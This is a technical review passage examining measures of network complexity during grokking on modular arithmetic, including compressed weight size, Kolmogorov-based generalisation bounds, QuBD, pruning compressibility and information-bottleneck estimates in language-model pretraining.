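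The measured complexity also depends on the compressor. De Rooij and Vitányi compressed a small picture of a mouse to 9,296 bits with bzip2 and 9,944 with gzip, but gzip did better on a garbled passage of Oscar Wilde. Their own compressor favoured rectangles over circles, although a circle is no more complicated. They also would not expect it to compress the digits of π well, even though a short program can print them.

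The waves that Nanda and colleagues found in a grokked network are a similar case. Truncation can detect that a matrix uses only ten directions, but bzip2 cannot replace a column of 113 rounded cosines with the one frequency that generates them. The compressed size therefore probably overstates the complexity of the generalising solution. This bias makes a fall in complexity at grokking harder to find, so an observed fall is more credible.

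Rounding the weights can produce the same border artefacts as the shades of coffee. Suppose 128 weights are all close to 0.15 and differ only by noise. With Δ = 0.1, the border between two bins lies at exactly 0.15, so about half the weights round to 0.1 and the rest to 0.2. The compressor then needs about 128 bits to record which weights went to which bin. With Δ = 0.11, all the weights round to 0.11 and take almost no space. The search over Δ should avoid some of these artefacts, but a single Δ can't avoid them for every cluster of weights in every matrix. Repeating the measurement with all the bins shifted by half a width would show how much of a curve depends on where the borders fall.

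### How much loss to allow

DeMoss and colleagues mainly use ε = 1 nat (1.44 bits), which is a generous allowance. A network that guesses at random among 113 answers has a loss of ln 113, or about 4.7 nats. If a network has memorised all 2,554 training pairs for addition, its coarse-grained version could forget about 540 of them, guess those answers, and still stay within the allowance. The reported size may therefore describe a network that has lost about a fifth of what the original had memorised.

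MDL offers a way to choose ε. Alice can send the simplified network and then spend extra bits correcting its mistakes. The best ε is the one that minimises the sum,

H(D | θ̂) + r_θ(θ̂),

where the first term covers the training answers and the second the simplified network. A lossy copy of the network can thus be part of a shorter lossless description of the data. With ε = 1, the corrections for 2,554 pairs take at most about 3,700 bits more than with the original weights. That is a small price if coarser weights save tens of thousands of bits, so a large ε is defensible as long as one adds the two terms. It is harder to defend when the file size appears alone as the network's complexity, because the cost of the forgotten answers is then missing.

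The allowance can also make the measured complexity low at the start of training. An untrained network usually has about the same loss as one whose weights are all zero, because both predict at chance. The search can then round every weight to zero, which makes the compressed file tiny even though the starting weights are random. As with the LMN, a low value indicates a good solution only once the network fits its training data.

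A larger ε gives a smaller file for the same network. DeMoss and colleagues fitted logarithmic curves to this trade-off for fully trained networks. Urdshals and colleagues also predict a logarithmic relation, with a slope that depends on the learning coefficient, but their theory concerns small ε. An allowance of a fifth of the chance-level loss is probably too large for the theory to apply.

### Training networks to be compressible

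DeMoss and colleagues also designed a regulariser, which combines weight decay, random noise in the weights and a penalty on the spread of the singular values. They start from a simple estimate of how much information one positive weight can hold:

I = log₂(largest size / precision).

A weight between 0 and 1 with a precision of 0.01 can hold log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. Halving the range or coarsening the precision to 0.02 removes one bit.

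Weight decay reduces the range of the weights' values, but a small weight can still carry information in its later digits. DeMoss and colleagues, who used weight decay at the same strength as Nanda and colleagues, report that this happened in their networks.

At each training step, DeMoss and colleagues add a new random number to every weight, compute the loss and its gradient with the noisy weights, and apply the resulting update to the clean ones. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 for addition and multiplication and 0.001 for subtraction and division. The network can't rely on differences between weights much smaller than this, so rounding the weights at about the same scale should barely hurt its performance.

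Information can also be spread over a whole matrix, where limits on individual weights do not control it well. For this, DeMoss and colleagues penalise the spectral entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, with pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …),

which they multiply by 0.1 and add to the loss. The exponential of this entropy, e^H, is the effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, introduced as a version of rank that can take any real value. Ordinary rank is a whole number, so it gives training no slope to follow. In the example above, the matrix has an ordinary rank of 128, because none of its singular values is exactly zero, but its effective rank is 20.6. Without the 115 weak ones it would be 13. Each of these is only a hundredth as strong as a main one, but together they add 7.6 to the effective rank, and the penalty encourages training to shrink them.

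Both the noise and the entropy penalty need weight decay to work well. If all the weights double, the shares pᵢ stay the same, so the entropy penalty doesn't change, while noise of a fixed size becomes half as large relative to the weights. Larger weights could therefore remove much of the effect of the noise, but weight decay penalises them.

The regulariser encourages the same properties that lower the complexity measure. The noise makes coarse rounding less harmful, and the entropy penalty allows matrices to be truncated further. DeMoss and colleagues found that networks trained with the regulariser compressed better than those trained with weight decay alone, but some of that advantage follows from the regulariser's design. The networks trained with weight decay alone are a fairer test of whether compressed size falls when a network groks, because nothing in their training directly penalises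 the spread of the singular values.

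## The rise and fall of compressed size in modular arithmetic

DeMoss and colleagues applied this measure to four operations mod 113. For addition and multiplication, they trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the table, about 2,554 pairs. For subtraction and division, they trained two-layer transformers on 30%, about 3,830 pairs. They trained each network without regularisation, with weight decay alone, or with their full regulariser, which adds noise and the entropy penalty to weight decay. Most of their graphs average six runs from different random starts.

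Without regularisation, the compressed size rose as the networks memorised their training pairs and stayed high, and the networks never generalised. With the full regulariser, it peaked at about the time they memorised the pairs and fell as test accuracy climbed. This happened on all four operations. Networks with weight decay alone also grokked. The main graphs of compressed size against accuracy don't include them, but DeMoss and colleagues treat them as following the same pattern.

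The regularised networks generalised at about step 1,000. In a plain-language summary of their work, DeMoss and colleagues describe a network with only a little weight decay, which fitted its training pairs after a few hundred steps but generalised at around step 100,000. The stronger weight decay in the main experiments therefore seems to have removed most of the delay. If complexity fell before generalisation in those runs, it did so in less than 1,000 steps. The unregularised runs were finite, so they can't show that such networks stay in the memorising phase "indefinitely", as DeMoss and colleagues put it. Power and colleagues trained a division network without weight decay, and it took nearly a million steps to generalise.

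### Checks on the curve

The rise and fall appeared at every distortion bound ε that DeMoss and colleagues tried. A larger ε made the files smaller but kept the shape of the curve. This is reassuring because at ε = 1 the simplified network can get about a fifth of its training pairs wrong, and the fall might have depended on those errors. It also makes a rounding artefact less likely, since the search usually selects a different bin width when ε changes.

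The two cruder measures, bzip2 on the raw weights and rounding without truncation, did much worse. DeMoss and colleagues caution that the small dip in the bzip2 curve may only reflect which patterns of weights bzip2 happens to compress well. Rounding alone showed a rise and fall in the networks with the full regulariser, but not in the weight-decay networks on addition and subtraction. In those networks, the fall in compressed size probably comes mostly from truncation, which means the matrices came to use fewer directions.

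The effective rank of the weights showed a similar pattern, staying near its maximum in the unregularised networks and falling in the regularised ones as they generalised. If a matrix is close to full rank, truncation saves nothing and the procedure can only shrink the file by rounding. This explains much of the difference in file size, but effective rank isn't an independent check on that difference, because the truncation step uses the same singular values.

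Measuring throughout training was a good choice, because a single measurement at the moment of grokking could overstate the complexity of the generalising solution. Truong found that the effective rank of a network's input table at that moment can be three to five times its final value.

### A bound on test error

DeMoss and colleagues link file size to generalisation through a formula from Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. As DeMoss and colleagues write it, with probability at least 1 − δ,

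R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[ (K(h) + 2 log K(h) + log(1/δ)) / 2n ].

- R(h) is the expected risk, the average error of the predictor h over all possible examples. Here that means the whole table, including the training pairs.
- R̂(h) is the empirical risk, its average error on the n training examples.
- K(h) is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. In practice, the size of a compressed file takes its place.
- 2 log K(h) is a small surcharge for stating how long the description is, so that Bob knows where it ends.
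- log(1/δ) allows for an unlucky training sample. For δ = 5% it adds only 3.

The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For one predictor fixed in advance, the chance that its error on n random examples is at least t below its true error is at most e^(−2nt²). But training chooses h after seeing the examples, so the guarantee has to cover every predictor at once. The proof therefore divides the permitted failure probability δ among all the predictors, and gives each one a share of 2^(−K(h)). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ · 2^(−K(h)) and solving for t gives

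t = √[ (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

Each extra bit of description halves a predictor's share of δ, which widens the gap that the bound allows between training error and true error. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that any way of dividing δ is valid, even one unrelated to how the network was trained, though a poor choice makes the bound loose. The division must still be chosen before seeing the data, as in the earlier counting argument.

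The derivation multiplies K(h) by ln 2 (about 0.69). Lotfi and colleagues include this factor, as does *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). DeMoss and colleagues omit it, which makes their bound looser but still valid.

### Why the bound is vacuous here

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous, meaning it excludes nothing. For addition, 2n is 5,108, so in the version without ln 2, the complexity term drops below 1 only if the network fits in about 5,100 bits. With ln 2, the limit is about 7,300 bits. Both limits are well below the 17,400 bits of the lookup table.

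| Description | Bits | Complexity term without ln 2 | Complexity term with ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 160 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Lookup table of training answers | 17,400 | 1.85 | 1.54 |
| Simplified transformer (rough estimate) | 160,000 to 210,000 | 5.6 to 6.4 | 4.7 to 5.3 |

The estimate for the transformer assumes that its main matrices take up 6.3 million bits, that bzip2 alone hardly shrinks them, and that the full method compresses them 30 to 40 times better. DeMoss and colleagues report that the bound was vacuous for all their networks, though lowest for those with the full regulariser. They attribute the vacuous bounds to large networks and a small dataset. Training on the whole table wouldn't have been enough, because at 160,000 bits the complexity term drops below 1 only with more than 55,000 training pairs, and the table has 12,769.

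If the estimate is roughly right, these networks don't compress their training answers, even after grokking. Alice would need fewer bits to send the lookup table. DeMoss and colleagues also plotted the total description length, which was smallest for the networks with the full regulariser. By MDL they are the best of these networks, but the lookup table would still be better.

The lookup table fails this test at every training set size because its length grows in proportion to n. The n therefore cancels out of the formula, and the complexity term stays at √(½ ln 113), or about 1.54. This agrees with the earlier argument that memorised answers give no reason to expect accuracy on other pairs.

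In the first version of the paper, DeMoss and colleagues wrote that they had not looked for the tightest possible bounds and were surprised to come as close as they did. Lotfi and colleagues made a more serious attempt, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models with nearly a billion weights by making the models compressible from the start. Training began from random weights and could move them only along a limited number of random directions. Bob can regenerate the starting weights and the directions from a random seed, so Alice only has to send the distance moved along each direction. Lotfi and colleagues also had a dataset of more than nine billion tokens (pieces of text).

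The same trick might work for modular addition. A transformer restricted to 1,000 directions, at four bits each, would take 4,000 bits to describe. If it made no training errors, this would guarantee an error rate of at most 74% on the whole table. This bound is weak, but it is slightly below the 79% error rate of a network that has memorised the training pairs and guesses the rest. It isn't clear whether a network this restricted could still grok.

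The formula has two other limitations. It requires a loss between 0 and 1, so it works for error rates but not for cross-entropy, where one confident mistake can add any number of bits to the loss. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) states the same restriction. Lotfi and colleagues avoid it by mixing the model's predictions with a little random guessing. If a tenth of the probability is spread evenly over 113 answers, the worst possible loss is about 10 bits. The complexity term must then be multiplied by the range of possible losses, which is also about 10 bits. DeMoss and colleagues interpret the risk as an entropy, but their formula has no such factor.

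The bound also applies to the simplified network, because the measured file size is that network's, whereas the accuracy curves are for the original network. Testing the simplified networks on unseen pairs would show whether the part that survives compression is the part that generalises.

### The bound in reverse

The same inequality gives a lower limit on complexity, which no compressor can provide. Suppose a memorising network gets all 2,554 training pairs right and guesses the rest, so it is wrong on 79% of the whole table. With ln 2 included, the inequality can then hold at the 5% level only if K(h) is at least about 4,600 bits.

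Once the network gets every pair right, its answers match those of the 160-bit rule. The complexity of the function it computes must therefore have fallen from over 4,600 bits to about 160, whatever caused the change. This fall is hard to use as an explanation of grokking, because it follows almost automatically from the network's generalising.

The compressed size of the weights could be large even if the network computed a simple function, for example if the weights kept traces of memorised answers that no longer affected the output. The bound therefore did not guarantee the fall that DeMoss and colleagues observed, which is an empirical finding about the weights.

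### Does compression imply generalisation?

Yang and colleagues tried to measure a network's description length without compressing its weights. They use a prequential code, in which Alice and Bob train the same network as the message goes along:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure. Both have the inputs.
2. Alice sends the first block of answers without a model.
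3. Both train the network on the answers sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block.
4. They repeat this until Bob has all the answers. He can then train the final network himself.

Bob ends up with the same network as Alice, although she never sends any weights. The prequential regret is the length of this message minus the number of bits needed to send the answers if Bob had the final network from the start. Yang and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, the expected regret is at least the description length of the final weights. They measure that length with a code based on how likely the training procedure is to produce those weights when the inputs are fixed and the answers vary at random.

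The condition is that the network must give its training answers at least as much probability as someone could give them by working backwards from the weights. Yang and colleagues note that the condition fails under strong memorisation, when the weights almost determine the training answers. Modular addition is an extreme case, because each pair has only one possible answer. Once the inputs are fixed, the description length in the theorem is therefore zero bits for both memorising and generalising networks. The condition also fails unless the network is perfectly certain of every training answer. At 99% confidence on each of 2,554 pairs, the probability of all the answers together is about seven in a trillion, and the condition requires a probability of 1. The theorem therefore can't distinguish the two phases of grokking.

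Yang and colleagues also derive two bounds on test error for a fixed collection of examples, split at random into a training set and a test set. Their code has to specify the split as well as the weights, and for 2,554 training pairs out of 12,769, the split takes about 9,200 bits. This appears to make both bounds vacuous. Suppose a network is right on every training pair and wrong on every other pair. The chance that a random split would put all its right answers in the training set and all its wrong answers in the test set is about one in 2^9,200. Because the code includes about 9,200 bits for the split, the bounds don't rule out events this unlikely. They therefore allow a test error of 100%, however small the regret. The same calculation applies to training and test sets of any size.

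Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, varying settings such as depth and weight decay. On CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test loss and training loss, compared with 0.25 for an earlier estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training set. On CIFAR-100, the correlation for the regret was also above 0.9.

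But Alice encodes each block after the first with a network that has not yet trained on it, so most of the message length is a sum of losses on unseen images. Subtracting the final training loss gives something close to the generalisation gap, measured on smaller training sets. A high correlation between this difference and the generalisation gap is therefore not surprising, and it is weak evidence that short descriptions lead to generalisation. Yang and colleagues also compared different finished networks, whereas grokking concerns how a single network changes during training. They did not test transformers, which they left to future work.

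### What the three conditions can show

The theory therefore adds little to the measurements, and the case for compression depends on the contrast between regularised and unregularised networks. DeMoss and colleagues would see the same contrast if simplification caused generalisation, if it followed generalisation, or if weight decay caused both separately.

A better control would keep the weight decay but prevent generalisation, for instance by training on too few pairs or on random answers. The unregularised networks can't serve as this control because they have no weight decay, which might cause the fall in compressed size by itself. Two of the four comparisons, subtraction and division, have a further problem, which is that the unregularised model "collapses during memorization". DeMoss and colleagues mention this in a caption but don't explain why it happens.

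The full regulariser directly favours compressible weights, so it causes some of the fall in the main graphs. The entropy penalty can't easily account for the whole curve, though, because it acts from the first step, but the compressed size rises at first. The training loss must outweigh the penalty while the network memorises. The later fall still suggests that the network has found a solution that needs fewer directions.

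The averages also hide the order of events. If six networks grok at slightly different steps, averaging smooths both the rise in accuracy and the fall in size, so the two curves can overlap even if the same change comes first in every run. Mehendale and Chopra, who cite this work, examined individual runs to study the order.

DeMoss and colleagues describe the change in complexity as a phase transition. In physics, a phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows, but they couldn't check for this because they used only one modulus and one network width. Comparing weight decay alone with the full regulariser is the most relevant test of causation, since both use the same weight decay but the full regulariser produces smaller files. If lower complexity drives generalisation, networks trained with the full regulariser should grok sooner. DeMoss and colleagues plot the accuracy of both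 groups but don't say which grokked sooner. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the full regulariser also adds noise to the weights.

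## Whether other measures show the same curve

In the networks that DeMoss and colleagues trained, compressed size rose during memorisation and fell during generalisation. Most researchers who have tracked grokking with quite different measures also report a fall in complexity during or after generalisation, but their results differ on whether complexity rises first. A rise tends to appear in measures that give an untrained network a low score, whereas some measures give an untrained network nearly the highest possible score.

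### Counting the noise in the weights

*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of weights without a file compressor. Its method, QuBD (Quantized Block Decomposition), uses a table of complexity values for tiny patterns. To build such tables, researchers ran huge numbers of very small Turing machines, idealised computers that write symbols on a tape, and recorded how often each pattern came out. A pattern that many small machines print probably has a short program, so a pattern that makes up a fraction f of all outputs gets a complexity of −log₂ f bits. The largest of these runs covered more than 26 trillion machines and took 450 days of processor time.

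The table stops at 4 × 4 squares of zeros and ones. An older technique, the block decomposition method, extends it to larger objects. It cuts the object into small blocks, adds up the table values of the distinct blocks, and adds log₂ n for each block that occurs n times. If every block has a table value of 1 bit, a sequence of four different blocks totals 4 bits, and a sequence with three copies of one block and one copy of another totals 1 + log₂ 3 + 1, or about 3.6 bits.

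QuBD applies this to a weight matrix in four steps.

1. Clip the most extreme 0.1% of the weights, then round each weight to one of 256 evenly spaced values, so that eight binary digits describe it.
2. Split the matrix into eight bit-planes. The top plane holds the first digit of every weight, the next plane holds the second digit, and so on.
3. Apply block decomposition to each plane and add up the results.
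4. Divide the total by the score of a random object of the same size.

With four binary digits instead of eight, the weights 4 and 13 become 0100 and 1101. Their bit-planes, from the highest digit to the lowest, are (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 1).

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues trained a fully connected network on half of the addition table mod 97. It fitted the training pairs within a few epochs (passes through the training set), and its test loss, measured on the other half, reached zero after about 1,000. The QuBD score did not rise during memorisation. It stayed high while the test loss was high, then began to fall once the test loss had reached zero, and kept falling.

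The score had hardly any room to rise, because random weights already score about 1 and memorising the training answers replaces their random digits with others that look random. The measure that DeMoss and colleagues used discards this noise, so it can start near zero for the same network. Whether complexity rises during memorisation therefore depends on whether the measure counts the noise in the starting weights. The two results are compatible, since the network can build up memorised information while the total disorder in its weights stays about the same.

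In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, the QuBD score fell at first and then rose as the network began to overfit. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues link this rise to memorisation. On modular addition, the network memorises before the score has fallen, which may be why the score doesn't rise with memorisation there.

QuBD has some weaknesses as a description length. Block decomposition ignores the order of the blocks. Suppose a matrix consists of 1,000 blocks in random order, half of them all zeros and half all ones. Describing it takes about 1,000 bits, but block decomposition adds only about 18 bits to the complexity of the two kinds of block. So, unlike the size of a compressed file plus its decompressor, the score is not an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity. The blocks are also too small to contain the long waves that a grokked network uses. Finally,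 shuffling the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change what the network computes, but it changes the blocks and may change the score.

The size of a fall also depends on the clipping. In 100 image models that other groups had already trained, the median score for the top bit-plane was 89% of the random value with the usual clipping, 78% with much lighter clipping, and 35% with none. With less clipping, a few extreme weights stretch the range, so most other weights round to the same few values. Weight decay could therefore lower the score by shrinking most of the weights and leaving a few large ones, even if those formed no pattern. Shrinking every weight by the same factor would not change the score, because the grid of 256 values would shrink too.

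The rounding may matter more than the table of Turing machines. When Bakhtiarifard and colleagues applied the file compressor gzip to the raw weights, the results hardly tracked learning, much as bzip2 had failed for DeMoss and colleagues. The trends were easier to see when gzip was applied to the bit-planes instead.

### The arrangement of the weights

*Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used block decomposition with rounding that heavy tails can't affect. It sorted each layer's weights into four bins, each containing a quarter of them. The four symbols, one for each bin, are therefore equally common throughout training, so the score can fall only if their arrangement becomes more regular.

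A 48-layer transformer, far deeper than the usual one or two layers, was trained on the four arithmetic operations mod 97. Complexity stayed on a high plateau between steps 100 and 1,000, while the network was memorising. It dropped steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as test accuracy rose, and was lowest at step 100,000. As with QuBD, complexity fell without rising first. Pictures of the weights changed from an even speckle to horizontal and vertical bands.

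Zhang and colleagues argue that their binning rules out weight decay as the explanation, but it rules out only uniform shrinking. Weight decay can also shrink all the weights of one unused neuron while training keeps the others large. That neuron's row or column then moves into the two middle bins, where only two of the four symbols remain, which halves the number of bits per weight and produces a band. The bands could therefore come from a newly learned rule, the removal of neurons the network no longer uses, or both.

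Much of the network was unnecessary by the end. Zhang and colleagues bypassed the attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions) one layer at a time. Accuracy collapsed when they did this in the early and late layers but hardly changed in layers 16 to 31. A short description of the network could leave out the heads in those layers, but the block score still includes their weights, so it probably overstates the complexity of the final solution.

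Zhang and colleagues also applied a Fourier transform to the table of embeddings and measured how unevenly its energy was spread over the frequencies. One of their measures, the inverse participation ratio, is 1/N if N components share the energy equally, so it would rise from 0.01 to 0.2 if the number of components dropped from 100 to 5. The ratio stayed low during memorisation, rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and then remained high.

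In the same network, the embeddings first spread out along their three main directions during memorisation and then contracted into a ring. Their spread therefore rose and fell, while the block score started high and only fell. The two measures can change differently because spread measures distances between points and the block score measures disorder. A small random cloud of points has little spread but a lot of disorder.

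In the same paper's simplified mathematical model, the number of active coefficients drops from about p² to about p (from 9,409 to 97 when p = 97). A penalty on the number of coefficients forces this drop, so it is not evidence about real networks. Zhang and colleagues present the model as an illustration and do not derive it from how transformers train.

### A codelength for uncertain weights

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, used a measure that gives noise no weight at all. They trained a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation s instead of a single number. Alice and Bob agree on a code that suits a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The cost of sending one weight is then

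½ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) / ln 2 bits.

This excludes the bits that only pick out a random value within Alice's curve, since she doesn't care which value Bob gets.

| Mean μ | Standard deviation s | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 6.6 |

A weight that the network doesn't use can stay as uncertain as the standard curve and add nothing to the total complexity, while a weight that has to be precise adds a lot even if its mean is zero. An untrained network's total depends on the means and standard deviations it starts with, so the experimenter partly decides whether complexity has room to rise.

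The network had to find the parity of three particular binary digits in an input that also contained 27 irrelevant random digits. Miller and colleagues varied the starting means, which changed both the initial error and the initial complexity. Across these runs, error fell first, then complexity. Test accuracy passed 95% while complexity was falling fastest. The runs with the longest delay spent the most time with low error and high complexity.

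This is the clearest link between a codelength and grokking outside the work of DeMoss and colleagues, but the codelength was part of the loss. Once the error is small, further training mainly reduces the codelength, so the fall in complexity is expected. The timing is more informative, because generalisation came during the fall.

Miller and colleagues also produced delayed generalisation in models that aren't neural networks. Their simplest case is linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of input features. They replaced each input x with four features, x, x², x³ and sin(100x), of which only the first was useful. They trained the model on two points, with starting weights of 0.0005 on the useful feature and 0.9 on each of the others. Test accuracy lagged well behind training accuracy until about epoch 1,000 and had nearly caught up by epoch 2,000. Without weight decay,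 the delay did not occur.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this example needs a contrived starting point, but it shows that generalisation can arrive late without any fall in the linear-mapping number (LMN). The model computes a single linear function of its four features throughout training, so its LMN is always 1. It also has no creases for a measure of local complexity to count. Its complexity does change when measured by the size of the weights.

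Miller and colleagues saw the same effect in Gaussian processes, which fit smooth curves to data and have only a few adjustable settings. In a regression task with two settings, they tried three starting points, and only the one with low error and high complexity led to grokking. For classification, they warn that complexity scores from different points in training aren't comparable, because training changes both the solution and the standard it is measured against. In MDL terms, Alice and Bob would be changing their code as they went along, so a message could get shorter just because the code had become more convenient.

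In another experiment, Miller and colleagues added irrelevant random digits to the inputs of six arithmetic tasks mod 7. The delay before generalisation grew roughly exponentially with the number of added digits. They suggest that the irrelevant digits add complicated ways to fit the training data but no simple ones, so training is more likely to find a complicated solution first.

### How many weights a network can lose

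Pruning offers a more practical definition of complexity. If a network works just as well after most of its weights have become zero, there is less to describe. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, removed the smallest weights from each layer and recorded test accuracy for every fraction removed. They averaged the accuracy over all fractions, from none of the weights to all of them, to get a number a, and defined compressibility as

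c = 1/(1 − a).

If a network keeps perfect accuracy until 80% of its weights are gone and then fails completely, a is 0.8 and c is 5.

Most studies of grokking compare a network before and after it generalises. Manning-Coe and colleagues instead compared networks that grok with networks that learn steadily. They trained both kinds on 70% of the addition table mod 113, using the same architecture and changing only the scale of the starting weights. Larger starting weights led to grokking. Both kinds learned the same features, with each neuron mainly following the sine and cosine of a single frequency.

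Their compressibility could still differ a lot. Smaller starting weights gave more compressible solutions in the networks that learned steadily, but the starting scale made no significant difference in those that grokked. None of the grokking networks was as compressible as the best of the steady learners. With ten times the usual weight decay and small starting weights, a network could lose 95% of its weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. Increasing the weight decay by a further 30% stopped the network from learning at all.

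The pattern also depended on the batch size (the number of examples per training step) and the task. In networks that learned steadily, more compressible solutions had a higher training loss, as expected if training trades accuracy of fit for simplicity. But this trade-off disappeared when Manning-Coe and colleagues raised the batch size from 64 to 200. It also did not appear in their other task, classifying snapshots of a simulated magnet as ordered or disordered.

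Among finished networks, compressibility did not correlate with test loss. It also showed no relation to the local learning coefficient, although Urdshals and colleagues had found that this coefficient predicted how coarsely one could round a language model's weights. Tolerance to rounding and tolerance to pruning appear to be different properties, since a weight can be too large to delete and still not need much precision.

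These comparisons don't rule out that complexity falls within a single run, but the measure is poorly suited to testing that because it uses test accuracy. Suppose a network has memorised its training pairs and gets 5% of the test pairs right. Unless pruning improves its accuracy, a can't exceed 0.05, and c can't exceed 1.05. This limit on c would hold even if the network could lose most of its weights and still get every training pair right. Measured compressibility must therefore start low and can rise only when the network generalises. Repeating the measurement with training accuracy would show how compressible the memorised solution is.

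The measure is informative after generalisation. In the networks that grokked modular addition, compressibility peaked just after test accuracy began to rise, at 67% above its final value, then declined as the neurons became more sharply tuned to their frequencies. Networks that learned steadily showed a similar peak, 50% above the final value. By this measure, the solution becomes slightly more complicated after generalising, whereas the QuBD score continues to fall. One possible reason is that sharper tuning spreads the computation over more weights, which makes each weight harder to delete but gives the matrix a more regular pattern. Nobody has tested this by applying both measures to the same network.

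### Information in the activity of neurons

All the measures so far in this section describe weights. An older line of research asks how much the activity of the neurons reveals about the input. Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 2000 as a way to define the best internal representation. If X is the input, Y the correct answer and T the activity of a hidden layer, the best T minimises

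I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

where I is mutual information, in bits, and β sets how much the answer matters relative to the savings. For addition mod 113, naming a pair takes 13.6 bits and naming its sum takes 6.8. An ideal hidden layer keeps the 6.8 bits that determine the sum and discards the other 6.8, which only specify which of the 113 pairs with that sum came in.

In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks train in two phases. In a short fitting phase, I(X; T) and I(T; Y) both increase. In a much longer compression phase, I(X; T) decreases while I(T; Y) stays high, and they connected this phase with generalisation. If they are right, grokking might be an unusually visible case of this compression.

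Andrew Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 that the compression phase mostly reflects the choice of activation function. The early networks used tanh neurons, whose output flattens out near −1 and 1. To measure mutual information, researchers sort each neuron's output into bins. Suppose a tanh neuron's weighted input is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and its output is sorted into ten equal bins between −1 and 1. The binned output then carries about 2.5 bits of information. If training makes the weights 20 times larger, most outputs fall in the two outermost bins, and the information drops to about 1.7 bits. The neuron still gives a different output for every different input, so in principle no information has been lost. Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in networks with linear neurons or ReLUs. They also found networks that generalised without compressing, and others that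 did the reverse.

de Mello Koch and Ghosh returned to the idea in the context of grokking. They proposed that three events coincide, namely the end of fitting in grokking, the moment when the test loss starts its final descent, and the point where I(X; T) begins to fall. On permutations of five objects, I(X; T) peaked at around step 100,000, when test accuracy began to improve, and settled some time before step 1,000,000. Their main runs had no weight decay. When they added it, grokking came earlier and the three events still coincided. The turning point was also about the same in both layers of the transformer.

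However, they describe the first event in one place as the step at which training accuracy becomes perfect, and in another as the step at which the network starts to generalise. In grokking, these steps can be very far apart. I(X; T) gives an early sign of generalisation if it turns when the network fits the training data, but not if it turns when test accuracy starts to rise.

The objection about bins applies here in a different form. Their transformers used GELU neurons, which flatten out only on the negative side, so the tanh explanation does not directly apply. But the estimate covers one neuron at a time, and each input occurs only once in the table. The input determines the neuron's bin, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the neuron's histogram. It falls when the neuron's outputs concentrate in fewer bins, which could happen because the neuron has become more selective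 and outputs values near zero for most inputs. Even if every neuron did this, the layer as a whole could still distinguish every input, so a fall in this estimate doesn't establish that the network has discarded information about its inputs.

### Expansion and compression in language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in the pretraining of large language models, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Binning is impractical for models of this size, so they used a softer estimate:

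1. Scale the model's internal vector for each token to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 random directions, and give each vector a share in each of them according to how closely they align.
3. Average the shares over all the vectors in a layer and compute the entropy.
4. Repeat this for the vectors that belong to each particular token, average those entropies, and subtract the average from the total.

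The result estimates how much information the representation contains about the current token. Repeating the procedure with the next token estimates I(T; Y). The procedure uses only the directions of the activation vectors, so shrinking the activations alone does not lower the estimate.

OLMo2 is an openly documented family of models. In the versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, both kinds of information increased at first. Information about the input then fell slowly for most of pretraining, starting at about the point where the loss levelled off. The version with 1 billion weights showed the same initial increase, but then oscillated and drifted slightly away from optimal compression. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model must be large enough to compress data of a given complexity.

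Whether a model reaches the compression phase appears to depend on its size relative to the amount of data, as well as on how long it trains. In the Pythia family, a model with 1.4 billion weights went through expansion and then compression, while one with 6.9 billion was still expanding late in training. The Pythia models had seen about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2. Conklin and colleagues conclude that the larger Pythia was undertrained and that the smaller one may have compressed well because it had less to compress.

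In a comparison of 47 finished models, those with more information about the next token per bit of information about the current one did better on a set of benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. This is some evidence of a link with performance but little evidence about grokking, because Pythia's checkpoints come from a single pass through the data and so have no memorisation point followed by a long wait. The estimate also has a narrower meaning than the word "forgetting" suggests. If a model represents the same token more differently in different contexts, the vectors contain less information about the token itself but more about its surroundings. In the larger OLMo2 models, a greater share of the information was about context than in the smallest one.

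### Compressed representations and compressed weights

The information in a network's representations can be small when the information in its weights is large, and vice versa. For example, a network could memorise 2,554 pairs for addition mod 113 and keep only the stored answer in its last hidden layer. On the training pairs, this layer would be optimal by the information bottleneck standard, because it keeps the bits that determine the answer and nothing else. But the weights would still have to hold a lookup table of 17,400 bits, and the network would do no better than guessing on the remaining pairs.

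Conversely, a network could carry both input numbers unchanged through several layers and apply the rule only at the end. Its hidden layers would keep all 13.6 bits of information about the pair, even though the whole program could be very short.

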